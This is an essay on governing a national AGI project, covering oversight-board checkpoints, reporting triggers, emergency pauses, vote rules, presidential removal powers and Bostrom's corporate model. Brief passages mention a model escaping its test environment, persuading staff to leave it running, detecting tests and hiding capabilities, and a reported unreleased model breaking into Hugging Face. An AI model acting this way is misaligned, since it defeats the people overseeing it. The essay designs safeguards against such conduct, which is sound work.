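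The fourth checkpoint could overwhelm the board. Read literally, it covers every request for another database or rack of chips, each with its own safety case. The White House had this problem when the president had to approve every nuclear spacecraft, however little plutonium it carried. The board could instead approve classes of permission in advance and let staff handle requests that fit them.

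Hastings-Woodhouse proposes extra rules for using M to speed up AI research. The safety teams would write a plan that limits AI systems' authority, and the board would have to approve it. She would also cap the speed-up, because people have to check the work. If AI made development 30 times faster, a task that used to need 40 hours of human review a week might need 1,200, which would take 30 full-time reviewers instead of one.

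She suggests simple majorities for low-risk, easily reversed decisions, such as approving a new evaluation method or changing the reporting requirements. Decisions with larger and possibly permanent consequences, including internal deployment and resuming a paused run, would require a supermajority.

Putting the reporting requirements in the first group looks like a mistake. Suppose three of the five members want the project to move faster but can't get the fourth vote they need to send M into post-training. They could still vote 3 to 2 to require fewer reports, and the two who objected would then know less about the next model. Loosening the reporting rules should require the same majority as approving a checkpoint, while tightening them could require only three votes.

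### Three triggers for a report

Technical teams would have to report to the board at regular intervals (such as every quarter), whenever effective compute had grown by a set multiple, and whenever a model showed an ability on a predetermined list. The reports would also go to designated executive branch officials and to the audit and risk teams. The training run would continue while people read the reports, because they would not be requests for permission.

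The choice of multiple matters a good deal when a new model uses far more compute than the previous one. Suppose M's training will use 16 times the effective compute of the previous model, at a steady rate over 160 days. M passes the previous model's total on day 10. If the team has to report at every doubling, it reports four times, on days 20, 40, 80 and 160. If it reports at every fourfold rise, it reports twice, on days 40 and 160. If it reports only at every sixfold rise, it reports once, on day 60, and then trains for another 100 days without reaching the next trigger, at 36 times the previous model's effective compute. A quarterly report would fall in the middle of that gap. If M suddenly learned to escape its testing environment on day 70, only the list of abilities would require a report that day.

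These multiples come from the company safety frameworks as Hastings-Woodhouse described them in September 2025. The doubling rule, from OpenAI's original framework of December 2023, seems to have been out of date by then. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which took effect that April, the company decides what to test mainly based on its deployment plans. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI intends to release, and AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff use them. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI picks a suitable point during development to apply the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, confirms that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on specific legal compute thresholds.

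OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the document dates to 2023, when many of the dangers it addressed were still theoretical. The fourfold and sixfold rules, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are also 2025 figures, and either company may have changed its rule since. A national project wouldn't have to copy any of the three, but doubling seems the best of them for such a project, since a few extra reports cost very little compared with a frontier training run.

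The list of abilities has a different weakness, because people can only list what they think a model might do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's new monitoring wasn't running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. Hastings-Woodhouse would set the reporting thresholds well below the level of danger that requires a pause, which would catch some abilities early, but not those that nobody had thought to list.

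For urgent reports, Hastings-Woodhouse would adapt CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to warn top officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs drills in which it tries to deliver these warnings in under ten minutes.

### How a junior engineer could stop a run

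Suppose an engineer on the night shift notices that M, partway through training, is trying to reach a computer outside its testing environment. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the pause would go roughly like this:

1. At 2:00 a.m. the engineer tells the point of contact to stop the run. Senior staff take turns in this job, and whoever has it stays away from M, so that M can't persuade them to leave it running. No one else has to agree.
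2. By 3:00 the engineer has sent the compliance and risk teams a report justifying the halt.
3. If those teams find the threat credible, the board and a designated senior official in the executive branch hear about it within several more hours.
4. The longer the pause lasts, the more senior the person who has to approve its extension.
5. If nobody at a lower level has resolved the concern, the board decides whether to resume. The team has to present a safety case, and resuming takes a supermajority.

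Other industries give junior staff similar powers. Anyone working on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops it. After several fatal crashes in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew members to challenge their captains. An AI project has another reason to let staff act first, because some researchers think an AI could improve itself drastically within hours or even minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this speculative but says nobody has thoroughly refuted it.

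False alarms would probably be tolerable. If each of a project's 200 technical staff had a 1 percent chance of mistakenly stopping a run in a given month, there would be about two mistaken halts a month. If each lasted six hours, the project would lose less than 2 percent of its time. A saboteur could do more damage by raising one alarm after another. Hastings-Woodhouse offers an alternative in which staff can only request a pause and another team quickly reviews the request, but that might be too slow in the emergencies that matter most.

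Her rules leave it unclear what happens if nobody approves an extension. If a longer pause needs senior approval, a pause without it presumably ends, and M could start training again just because no manager was available. But she also wants the team to present a safety case before training resumes, which suggests that M stays off until the board votes. The second reading fits her purpose much better, but the project's charter would have to state it explicitly. The charter would also have to say whether a manager who considers a concern resolved can restart the run alone.

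OpenAI now automates part of this process. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, guidelines the company published in September 2026 require training to stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. A national project could add the same rule, which would work even if the engineer on duty had missed what M was doing.

The president could also order an immediate halt, for example if the project provoked a crisis with a rival government. For security, the data center would have no outside connection and therefore no remote off switch, so the president would have to go through the same point of contact. It would be wise to have a second contact. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say who could end such a halt. The board could determine whether M was still safe to train, but it wouldn't be qualified to judge whether the crisis was over. The sensible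 rule would let training resume only when the president lifts the order and the board approves.

Employees would raise less urgent concerns through a dissent channel modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would have to try to resolve the disagreement, and the employee could appeal. An employee who wanted to stay anonymous could have someone else present the case.

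### When empty seats block every vote

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't define a supermajority. If Congress created a five-seat board, like the two nuclear bodies, a three-fifths rule would require three votes, the same as a simple majority. A two-thirds rule would require four. Since no party could hold more than three seats, at least one of those four votes would have to come from outside the largest party.

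The definition matters even more once seats are empty. Congress could require two-thirds of all the seats or two-thirds of the members in office:

| Members in office | Votes needed if the rule counts all five seats | Votes needed if the rule counts members in office |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4, so everyone must agree | 3 |
| 3 | 4, which is impossible | 2 |
| 2 | 4, which is impossible | 2 |

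If the rule counts all five seats and two members resign, the project can't pass any checkpoint, even if the three remaining members all think M is safe. It also can't resume a paused run, so a junior engineer's false alarm could stop M's training until the Senate confirmed somebody. Something similar happened at the Federal Election Commission, which has six seats and needs four votes for most important actions. For much of the period from September 2019 to December 2020, it had only three members and couldn't open investigations.

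If the rule counts only members in office, two people could authorize the training of a superintelligence. A president who wanted fast approvals could leave three seats empty and rely on two sympathetic members. If the rule counts every seat, senators who opposed the project could stop it by refusing to confirm anyone, without voting to end it.

The safer choice is to count all seats and deal with vacancies separately. Congress could let members stay until their successors arrive, or name alternates whom the Senate has already confirmed. This would make a deadlock less likely, and if one did happen, M would stay where it was.

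Under OpenAI's September guidelines, as 卜 describes them, a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review each safety case, and any of them can veto the run. Before they review it, a colleague from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. On a five-member board that needs four votes to approve a run, two members would have to object to block it. But OpenAI's reviewers are all insiders, and the executives who run its research may find it harder to say no than outsiders would. A dissent report would be useful to both insiders and outsiders, and a statutory board could require one.

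### Where safety ends and strategy begins

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to limit itself to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic uses of M to other officials. If the board stopped a training run, it wouldn't decide whether to negotiate with China afterward. A separate intelligence and planning division, perhaps in the Defense Department, would track rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as stolen weights, a threat of war or an attempted coup by people inside the project. It would be independent of the people building AGI, who might otherwise exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had caused much of the project's haste.

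The division of labor is also meant to stop the board from becoming too powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse otherwise leaves concentration of power outside her paper's scope, though she notes that the danger already exists at a few large companies. This is a significant omission for a centralized project, because a board that votes only on technical safety could approve a perfectly controllable M for a president who planned to misuse it.

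Hastings-Woodhouse admits that safety and strategy overlap. If staff used M to forecast world events, for example, the board could check how often M made things up, but would find it much harder to judge whether forecasting a war might help cause it.

The overlap is worst when the board decides how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the safety case estimates a 2 percent chance of losing control of M, and the board's limit is 1 percent, so the board should refuse. Then the intelligence division reports that China is two months from finishing a similar model with hardly any safeguards. One member argues that refusing M no longer protects anyone, because the world will face the danger anyway. Another replies that two dangerous models are worse than one. Both arguments are about safety, but both depend on a view on China.

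OpenAI's 2025 framework had a rule for a similar situation. If another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements, but only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announced the change, and its safeguards stayed stronger than the other developer's. A secret government project would struggle to meet the last two conditions, since it might not want to announce anything and might know very little about China's safeguards.

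Hastings-Woodhouse is also inconsistent about who decides. When she describes the risk monitoring team, she separates assessing a risk, which is factual, from managing it, which involves value judgments. She counts the decision to train or deploy a new model as risk management, which she assigns jointly to the board, the safety teams, the project's leadership and the geopolitics division. But in her section on the board, she gives it the job of approving training. If Congress copied both passages into law, the geopolitics division could claim a say in every training run.

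A better arrangement would be for Congress or the president to set the acceptable level of risk in advance, openly taking rivals into account, and for the board to decide only whether M meets it. Politicians would be tempted to change the level whenever it was inconvenient, but they would have to do so on the record. The board's experts also wouldn't have to present a judgment about China as a technical finding.

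### If nobody can write the safety case

The board's rules may be impossible to satisfy for now. Hastings-Woodhouse says researchers can't yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Models can sometimes detect tests and may hide what they can do. In principle, a team could show that M was safe by thoroughly understanding its internal workings or by proving mathematically that it couldn't do certain things, but neither method is ready. She concludes that a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, which would delay AGI.

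A year later, OpenAI described the problem in much the same way. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that now makes up much of post-training. But it calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star," because each new level of ability brings complications that are hard to predict. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn these practices into rules.

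A strict board would therefore refuse M at the first checkpoint, and a lenient one would accept a weaker document as a safety case. The congressional commission, which wanted the United States to race to AGI, would presumably think a strict board would make the country lose. Hastings-Woodhouse replies that a single project could enforce one set of limits without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. She points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

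That works for domestic rivals but not for China. For a long pause, she proposes that the United States tell China it has stopped, ideally provide evidence of the danger that China can verify, and seek a treaty. This may well be the best option available, but the board would have no power to pursue it. If the board stopped American training and other officials then declined to negotiate, China could catch up while the American project waited. Board members would know this when they voted, so even if they tried to consider only technical safety, they would have a reason to be lenient.

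### Public release and a president who disagrees

None of the four checkpoints covers external deployment, so Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't require the board's approval before M is released to the public. The board could order the project to stop deploying a model, and the project would have to stop if M crossed an agreed danger threshold. Release might count as an expansion of permissions, but that checkpoint is about what M can access, not who can use it. By contrast, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats external deployment as a separate stage after research and internal deployment. Congress could add a fifth checkpoint for external deployment.

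Giving M to the armed forces would be harder to fit into the design because it is a strategic use. The board might approve M for cyberdefense research inside the project and then have no say when the Pentagon asked for a copy. As a sensible compromise, the board could certify that M was safe to operate in a particular military system, and the president could decide whether to use it there.

It is also unclear who would propose a training run. The board can permit a run but doesn't order one, and Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't name an official who would run the project. In one passage she counts the board as part of the project's leadership, along with people from the executive branch. That would weaken the design, because the board would share responsibility for the success of a project whose safety it is supposed to judge. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress later abolished, had the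 same conflict.

The biggest gap in her proposal is what happens when the president disagrees with the board. She lets the president stop a run alone, but not start one. Suppose the rule requires four votes and the board votes only three to two to train M, but the president wants to go ahead anyway. A law that required the board's approval would presumably forbid the run, but Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say whether the president could appeal, ask for a second vote or order the project to proceed. The president could also declare that beating China to a new model is a question of strategy and therefore outside the board's authority. Staff at the data center would then have no rule for deciding whether to follow the board's refusal or the president's order.

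## Whether a president could overrule or remove such a board

Since June 29, 2026, a president has almost certainly been able to dismiss the members of a board like Hastings-Woodhouse's for refusing a training run. It would be harder for the president to start the run without the board's approval, if Congress had worded the law well. The two nuclear bodies she drew on both faced versions of this problem in 2025 and 2026.

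### What happened to the two nuclear safety bodies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes binding rules, issues orders, decides legal disputes and can stop a company from running a reactor by withholding its license. NRC commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, with one ending each June, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026). The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) does not issue licenses, and the energy secretary may reject its recommendations. The Spokesman-Review quotes a description of the board as operating "with the power of persuasion."

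Executive Order 14215, which President Trump signed on February 18, 2025, requires independent regulators, including the NRC, to send significant draft rules to the White House for review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. In May 2025, a second order required the NRC to overhaul its regulations. A letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September 2026 lists 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents under revision.

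Three weeks after the May order, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former NRC chairman. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the email firing him, quoted in NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman said that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction." No president had fired an NRC commissioner since the agency began in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Even the Breakthrough Institute (2025), which favors nuclear power, thought the firing raised serious questions about the administration's strategy.

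Another commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned in July. ExchangeMonitor reports that at one point that year the NRC had only two members, one short of the quorum it needs to act. By December 22 it had five again, three Republicans and two Democrats, according to Nuclear News' *The NRC is back to five commissioners* (2026). *NRC members called back to Capitol Hill* (Portuondo, 2026) describes the NRC's new chair, Ho Nieh, trying to reassure lawmakers in the spring that the agency was not losing its independence.

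The DNFSB lost its quorum even though no member was fired. Its chair retired at the end of January 2025, leaving two of five members. One of those two reached the end of his term in October, which left Patricia Lee as the only member. A 2020 defense law stops most members from staying on after their terms expire, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. In a January 2026 letter to Congress (DNFSB, 2026), Lee wrote that the Energy Department had not formally denied the board any information, but she raised concerns about delays and access. By the end of April, an old dispute over the board's access to staff and records had resumed, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE tightens DNFSB investigative access*.

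### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

The Constitution explains how the president appoints senior officials but doesn't mention firing them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that President Wilson could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In 1933, President Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving a cause. Humphrey died, and the executor of his estate sued for his back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court unanimously sided with the estate. It held that Congress could protect commissioners from removal without cause because the FTC's work was mostly legislative and judicial. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection, including the NRC.

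The Supreme Court narrowed *Humphrey's Executor* in 2010 and 2020. In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and lost 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will, and the Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. It counted three of the FTC's powers as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies, and suing in federal court.

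The majority left open whether its reasoning applies to bodies that only investigate and inform Congress, to special courts such as the Tax Court, or to the Federal Reserve, which follows a tradition going back to the first national banks. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook keep her job for now. Lawyers disagree about how much that ruling settled. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) treats it as upholding the governors' protection from removal without cause, while the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* calls it a narrow decision that Cook should have had a chance to argue her case.

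*Slaughter* struck down only the FTC's protection. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) cites the Harvard lawyer Ari Peskoe's point that the ruling didn't explicitly end the similar protection at the federal energy regulator. The same is true of the NRC. But like the FTC, the NRC makes binding rules and decides cases, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent names it among the agencies that will probably come under the president's control.

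An AGI board would have trouble fitting any of the exceptions. Its lawyers could argue that it wouldn't enforce the law against private parties, since it would control only the government's own project. That argument seems weak, because deciding what a government laboratory may do is clearly an executive power. The board also couldn't rely on a historical tradition, since no similar board existed in the 1790s. A board that only investigated and reported, somewhat like the DNFSB, would have a better claim to protection. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't protect an AGI board's members from removal if it gives the board binding power.

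Congress could try giving the decision to federal judges, who have life tenure. A special court of such judges has approved secret surveillance warrants since 1978. But the Supreme Court might not accept that approving a training run is a judge's job, and the judges would depend heavily on expert advisers.

### Four ways around a refusal

Suppose the law says that nobody may start a frontier training run unless four of the board's five members certify it. The board votes three to two in favor of training model M, one vote short, and the president wants to go ahead anyway.

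The president could fire the two members who voted no, but the law requires four votes however many members are in office. The president would still need the Senate to confirm someone who would vote yes. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum and supermajority rules among the options Congress still has after *Slaughter*. Congress would also need to rule out temporary replacements. The general law on acting officials already excludes members of most independent boards, and the Senate can prevent recess appointments by meeting briefly every few days.

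A limit on how many members can come from one party would help less than it seems to. Sotomayor notes that a president can evade such limits by firing everyone from the other party, and the FTC had only its two Republicans left when she wrote. On the AGI board, the president could also look for an independent who agreed with the three supporters. The fired members could sue for their jobs, but they would almost certainly lose. Congress could still require the president to notify its intelligence committees of each dismissal and send them a record of the vote on M. This requirement would probably survive in court because it wouldn't prevent or delay the dismissal.

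A president can weaken an advisory board by leaving its seats empty. The DNFSB lost some of its formal powers that way, and work at the weapons sites continued. But if the project needs a certificate, an empty board can't issue one, so M stays untrained. The president would benefit from vacancies only if the law had a loophole, such as treating 30 days without a decision as consent or letting the board delegate its vote to staff. Delegation is common. ExchangeMonitor reports that the DNFSB's departing acting chair gave senior staff the authority to demand reports from the Energy Department. A law for AGI should forbid both loopholes for certificates, because no court could order the president to nominate new members or the Senate to confirm them.

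The president's third option is to give orders. The February 2025 order suggests one method, in which the attorney general decides that M isn't a "frontier" model under the law and instructs the board to accept that reading. Congress could make this difficult by defining the threshold as an amount of computation. The president could also skip the board and order the project's director to begin. A clear ban would make that order unlawful, and Congress could add that no federal money may pay for an uncertified run. Officials who knowingly spend money in violation of that limit can go to prison for up to two years, although the president could pardon them.

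The NRC once stopped reviewing a license for a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, which the Obama administration opposed. In *In re Aiken County* (2013), a federal appeals court ordered it to resume, because Congress had required the review and a president's policy objections didn't excuse ignoring the law. Some lawyers would argue that the president holds all executive power and can therefore make any subordinate's decision personally. *Slaughter* was only about dismissal, so it didn't settle that question.

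Finally, the president could claim emergency or defense powers. But the Defense Production Act covers contracts and supplies, and courts usually let a specific ban prevail over an older, general power. Congress could remove any doubt by writing that the ban applies despite every other law. The president would then have to rely on the Constitution, as Harry Truman did in 1952 when he seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he defies Congress. Roberts cited *Youngstown* in *Slaughter* as proof that the president is not all-powerful.

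*Youngstown* would give the board less protection than it gave the steel companies. Truman had taken private property, whereas M might be a weapon in a government laboratory, where a commander in chief has a better claim to decide. Congress might therefore prefer to write an emergency exception that requires the president to sign personally and tell congressional leaders within 48 hours. An expiry date wouldn't be enough, because M would still exist after the permission to train it ran out. The exception should also forbid anyone from using the weights until the board or Congress has approved them.

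### Who could sue over a secret run

A ban on uncertified runs can be enforced in court only if someone is able to sue. Federal courts hear suits only from people who have suffered a concrete injury or are about to. The states that won the Yucca Mountain case had nuclear waste awaiting disposal. A citizen who feared M would struggle to show a comparable injury, and wouldn't know that the run had started. The government could also use the state secrets privilege to keep the evidence out of court.

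A president has secretly bypassed a clear ban before. In 1978 Congress required court approval for wiretapping people inside the United States for foreign intelligence. After September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized wiretaps without it. Newspapers revealed the program in December 2005. In 2007 an appeals court dismissed one of the main lawsuits against the program because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had listened to them.

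The board itself would be in a poor position to sue. *Slaughter* counts suing on behalf of the United States as an executive power, so the president could order the board to drop the case. Individual members of Congress usually can't sue over a broken law either.

The most promising plaintiff is a company that the government has ordered to train M, because it would know about the run and would be in legal trouble whether it obeyed or refused. Congress could let it challenge the order before the surveillance court, which already handles classified cases. Yahoo fought a surveillance order there in 2007 and lost, but the judges heard its arguments in secret. If the company wanted the run as much as the president did, or if the government trained M in its own laboratory, there might be nobody to bring a case.

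Congress should therefore require the board to send every refusal to the intelligence committees the same day. The committees couldn't stop the run directly, but they could threaten the project's budget and question its director. They would at least know that a run without a certificate was illegal.

### Elected presidents and dismissible experts

Supporters of presidential control say a decision this important belongs with someone voters can remove. Rogers (2026), in *The executive branch needs an executive*, argues that voters can fire a president but not a commissioner. Roberts makes a similar point in *Slaughter*, that people know whom to blame when one person is in charge. He adds that agencies independent of the president still face political pressure, because Congress gains influence over them. If two experts blocked M and China then built something worse, voters could not punish either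 of them.

Supporters of independence reply that if the president can fire a board's members, the board can only advise. Sotomayor quotes *Humphrey's Executor*, which reasoned that people who hold office at someone's pleasure can't be expected to resist that person's will. The president may not even have to fire anyone. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor whom Clark and colleagues interviewed, recalls that the energy regulator resisted Trump's efforts to favor coal in his first term, but she strongly doubts that it would do so again.

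Electoral accountability is a weaker argument for presidential control over a secret AGI project than over the FTC. Voters can't judge a training run they haven't heard of, a run could finish years before the next election, and a second-term president can't be reelected. The board also has only the power to refuse, and a mistaken refusal is easier to undo than a mistaken approval.

The board would still do more than advise if the law required four votes and a certificate. To get around it, the president would have to fire the objectors, find a replacement and win a Senate vote. Caputo's seat at the NRC stayed empty for about five months, even though the president's party controlled the Senate. A similar delay would exceed the three months in Aschenbrenner's example. A determined president could move faster, and a friendly Senate might not ask many questions, so the board's strength would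 vary with each election.

A president who was sure the board was wrong could also take the lawful alternative of asking Congress to authorize M by statute, in closed session if necessary. This would leave the decision to elected officials without letting one of them make it alone. The request might fail because Congress did not act, as happened in 1952 when Truman invited Congress to decide what to do about the steel mills.

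## A company board decides: Bostrom's state-backed AGI corporation

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a model in which one or more corporations develop AGI, investors around the world can hold shares in them, and a host government, most likely the United States, supports and regulates the work. A president can fire the members of a government board but not the directors of a private company. Bostrom describes the model as close to the status quo and offers it for comparison with other designs, without much conviction that it is the best one.

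Bostrom's main example is a single American company, AGI Corp, whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange. The government could subsidize it, let it buy its competitors, and refuse licenses to any that were left. The government would also promise not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it, or make foreign shareholders sell. If the government formed a partnership with AGI Corp, much like the joint venture in Aschenbrenner's essay, the result would be a national AGI project. In looser versions, AGI Corp would be a regulated company with powerful supporters.

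### Who would approve a training run or a release

Bostrom says the corporation would manage its own research and choose which products to develop, who may buy them and on what conditions. He doesn't say who inside the company would make these choices. If AGI Corp were a Delaware company, as many large American companies are, state law would largely determine who makes them.

1. Management may be able to approve the run alone. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, executives have whatever duties the bylaws or the board give them, so a chief executive with a big enough budget might not have to ask anyone. Bostrom states only that fast progress will require executive discretion, and that a lot will depend on the values and competence of the people in charge.
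2. The board can reserve the decision for itself. Delaware law puts a company's business under the board's direction unless the charter provides otherwise. A majority of the directors present must vote in favor, so a tie fails.
3. Shareholders elect the directors and can usually remove them, but they don't vote on M unless the charter gives them that right. Bostrom says that voting shares would give investors some say over the technology, without explaining how.
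4. The host government can forbid the run by law or regulation. Bostrom states this part clearly. The government could block a release, or stop the development of more advanced models until the company met safety and security standards.

The same rules would apply to a release. Using M inside the company, or connecting it to more systems, would presumably count as managing research, so AGI Corp would make those decisions unless a law covered them.

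In a reply to a reader, Bostrom calls this a "dual veto structure", in which the company and the government must both favor a step before it can happen. But if the government had no rule about M yet, it would have to try to make one to stop the run, and if it did nothing, the run would go ahead. Bostrom accepts that regulation would be too slow if AI advanced very quickly. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials stationed inside the company, or an oversight board that monitors it continuously. The government would then learn about M sooner, but none of these gives it the right to stop M. A license that AGI Corp had to renew before each scale-up would give it that right, but Bostrom discusses licensing only as a way to keep other companies out.

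### A stronger charter, and who holds the votes

Bostrom briefly suggests ways to strengthen the charter. The board could meet more often than is usual at a large company and have its own resources and procedures for internal oversight. AGI Corp could also be a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Ideally, nonprofits that aim to benefit humanity would own a significant part of it.

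Bostrom doesn't propose a board vote on training runs or a supermajority requirement, but Delaware law allows both. A charter can require more than a simple majority, give some directors extra votes, and let one class of shareholders elect its own directors. AGI Corp could adopt most of Hastings-Woodhouse's four checkpoints this way without an act of Congress. The power to remove directors would belong to whoever controlled the shareholders' votes rather than to the president.

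A very small group might control most of the votes. To show how a company could separate profits from control, Bostrom imagines Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with 10 and Class C shares with 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A shares, while founders might receive Class C. If 90 of every 100 shares were Class A, nine were Class B and one was Class C, the Class C holders would own 1 percent of the company and cast about 85 percent of the votes. A foreign government that bought 20 percent of the company in Class A shares, the limit Bostrom suggests for one country, would have less than 2 percent of the votes. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but the model doesn't require this.

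### A divided board and a government that objects

Suppose M is ready and management wants to release it to the public on Monday. AGI Corp has nine directors. One is in the hospital, and the other eight are split four to four. The energy secretary has written to warn the company that M could help someone build a biological weapon and to ask the company to wait.

Under ordinary corporate law, the result depends on what the directors are voting on. If company policy requires the board to approve every release, the tie blocks M's release. If the chief executive already has authority to release products, the four objectors lack the fifth vote they need to take it away, and M is released on Monday. The secretary's letter has no legal force unless a statute, license or contract backs it, though it would probably worry some directors.

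Founders with 85 percent of the shareholder votes could also break the tie by removing the four objectors and electing replacements, perhaps within days by written consent. A charter can make this harder by staggering directors' terms, because shareholders then normally need cause to remove a director.

Now suppose a special charter requires six votes for a release and gives the government a golden share, a single share with a veto over certain decisions. The US government has held one in U.S. Steel since 2025. M would have four votes in favor, two short of the six required, and the government could forbid the release even if all nine directors supported it. Bostrom mentions golden shares only in a footnote. He thinks one in government hands can amount to soft nationalization, which would take AGI Corp further from his model.

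If there is no golden share and the company decides to go ahead, the president could use emergency powers. The Defense Production Act doesn't clearly let a president ban a release, but an order reserving AGI Corp's computing power for government work might leave too little to serve the public. The president could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for sanctions, to block foreigners' access to M. That act covers property in which foreigners have an interest, so the foreign shareholders Bostrom wants might strengthen the president's case, though a court could well doubt that a minority stake was enough. The president would probably manage to delay M but might later lose in court.

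The president would be in a stronger position if the board instead refused to supply M to the armed forces, because M would already exist and the Act works best for existing products. In an emergency, the government might therefore overcome the company's veto, while the company has no similar way to overcome the government's.

### Why Bostrom prefers this to a Manhattan Project

A corporation can start with rules that courts have long tested, while a new government project would have to invent its own. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate that includes some of its writers' own judgments, estimates that Bostrom's model would take months to set up, while a Manhattan Project would take years.

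Private investors would also pay for most of the work. Bostrom adds that property law has proved more reliable than promises between governments. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that atomic cooperation would continue after the war, but Congress ended it in 1946. By contrast, the U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts.

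Bostrom's case for dispersed ownership uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would score 0.96. He estimates that worldwide stock ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. His argument is fair on profits but much weaker on control, because a few holders of Class C shares could outvote everyone else.

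Bostrom also thinks that two vetoes are safer than one, and that a Manhattan Project has only the government's veto. That is true of a simple version, but Hastings-Woodhouse's board and the Harrises' three signatures would add vetoes inside a government project. Two vetoes also add little safety if both holders want to go ahead. AGI Corp would want the revenue from M, and the government might want to beat China. If the government had bought shares, as Bostrom would allow, it would also profit from the release.

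The company's veto is also effective only if it has few competitors. Bostrom points out that if one company declines to sell a harmful product, another may sell it instead. He takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several, though the number of companies largely determines whether a board's refusal would achieve anything.

### Shareholders, weak boards and a government that changes its mind

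A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* on the grounds that directors' duty to shareholders would outweigh any duty to humanity. Bostrom doesn't seem to have replied, but his paper has a partial answer. Ordinary boards have a lot of freedom in practice, and the board of a public benefit corporation has more. Shareholders might also care about more than profit, because they would have to live in the world that M changed.

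Delaware law has since shifted in Bostrom's favor. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of a conventional company may consider other people's interests only as far as doing so benefits shareholders financially. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to get shareholders the best price when they sell control of the company. By the same reasoning, AGI Corp's directors could turn down a profitable release because M was dangerous.

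They would rarely have to. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation that neglected its mission. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a plaintiff must own 2 percent of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, as little as $2 million worth. Most governments could afford that. Winning would be much harder, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Owning the company's stock isn't by itself a conflict of interest, so a director who stood to make a fortune from M could still be considered disinterested.

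Another reader worried that the people who run a corporation can use it for their own ends. Bostrom replied that government officials and the heads of universities and charities misuse their positions too, and that critics need a reason to think companies are worse. He later wrote that the answer may depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to lead each kind of project. That is reasonable, but it weakens his case for corporate law, which is supposed to work whoever is in charge. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on their executives' reports, so a board that approved M because management called it safe would probably face no penalty, even if management was wrong.

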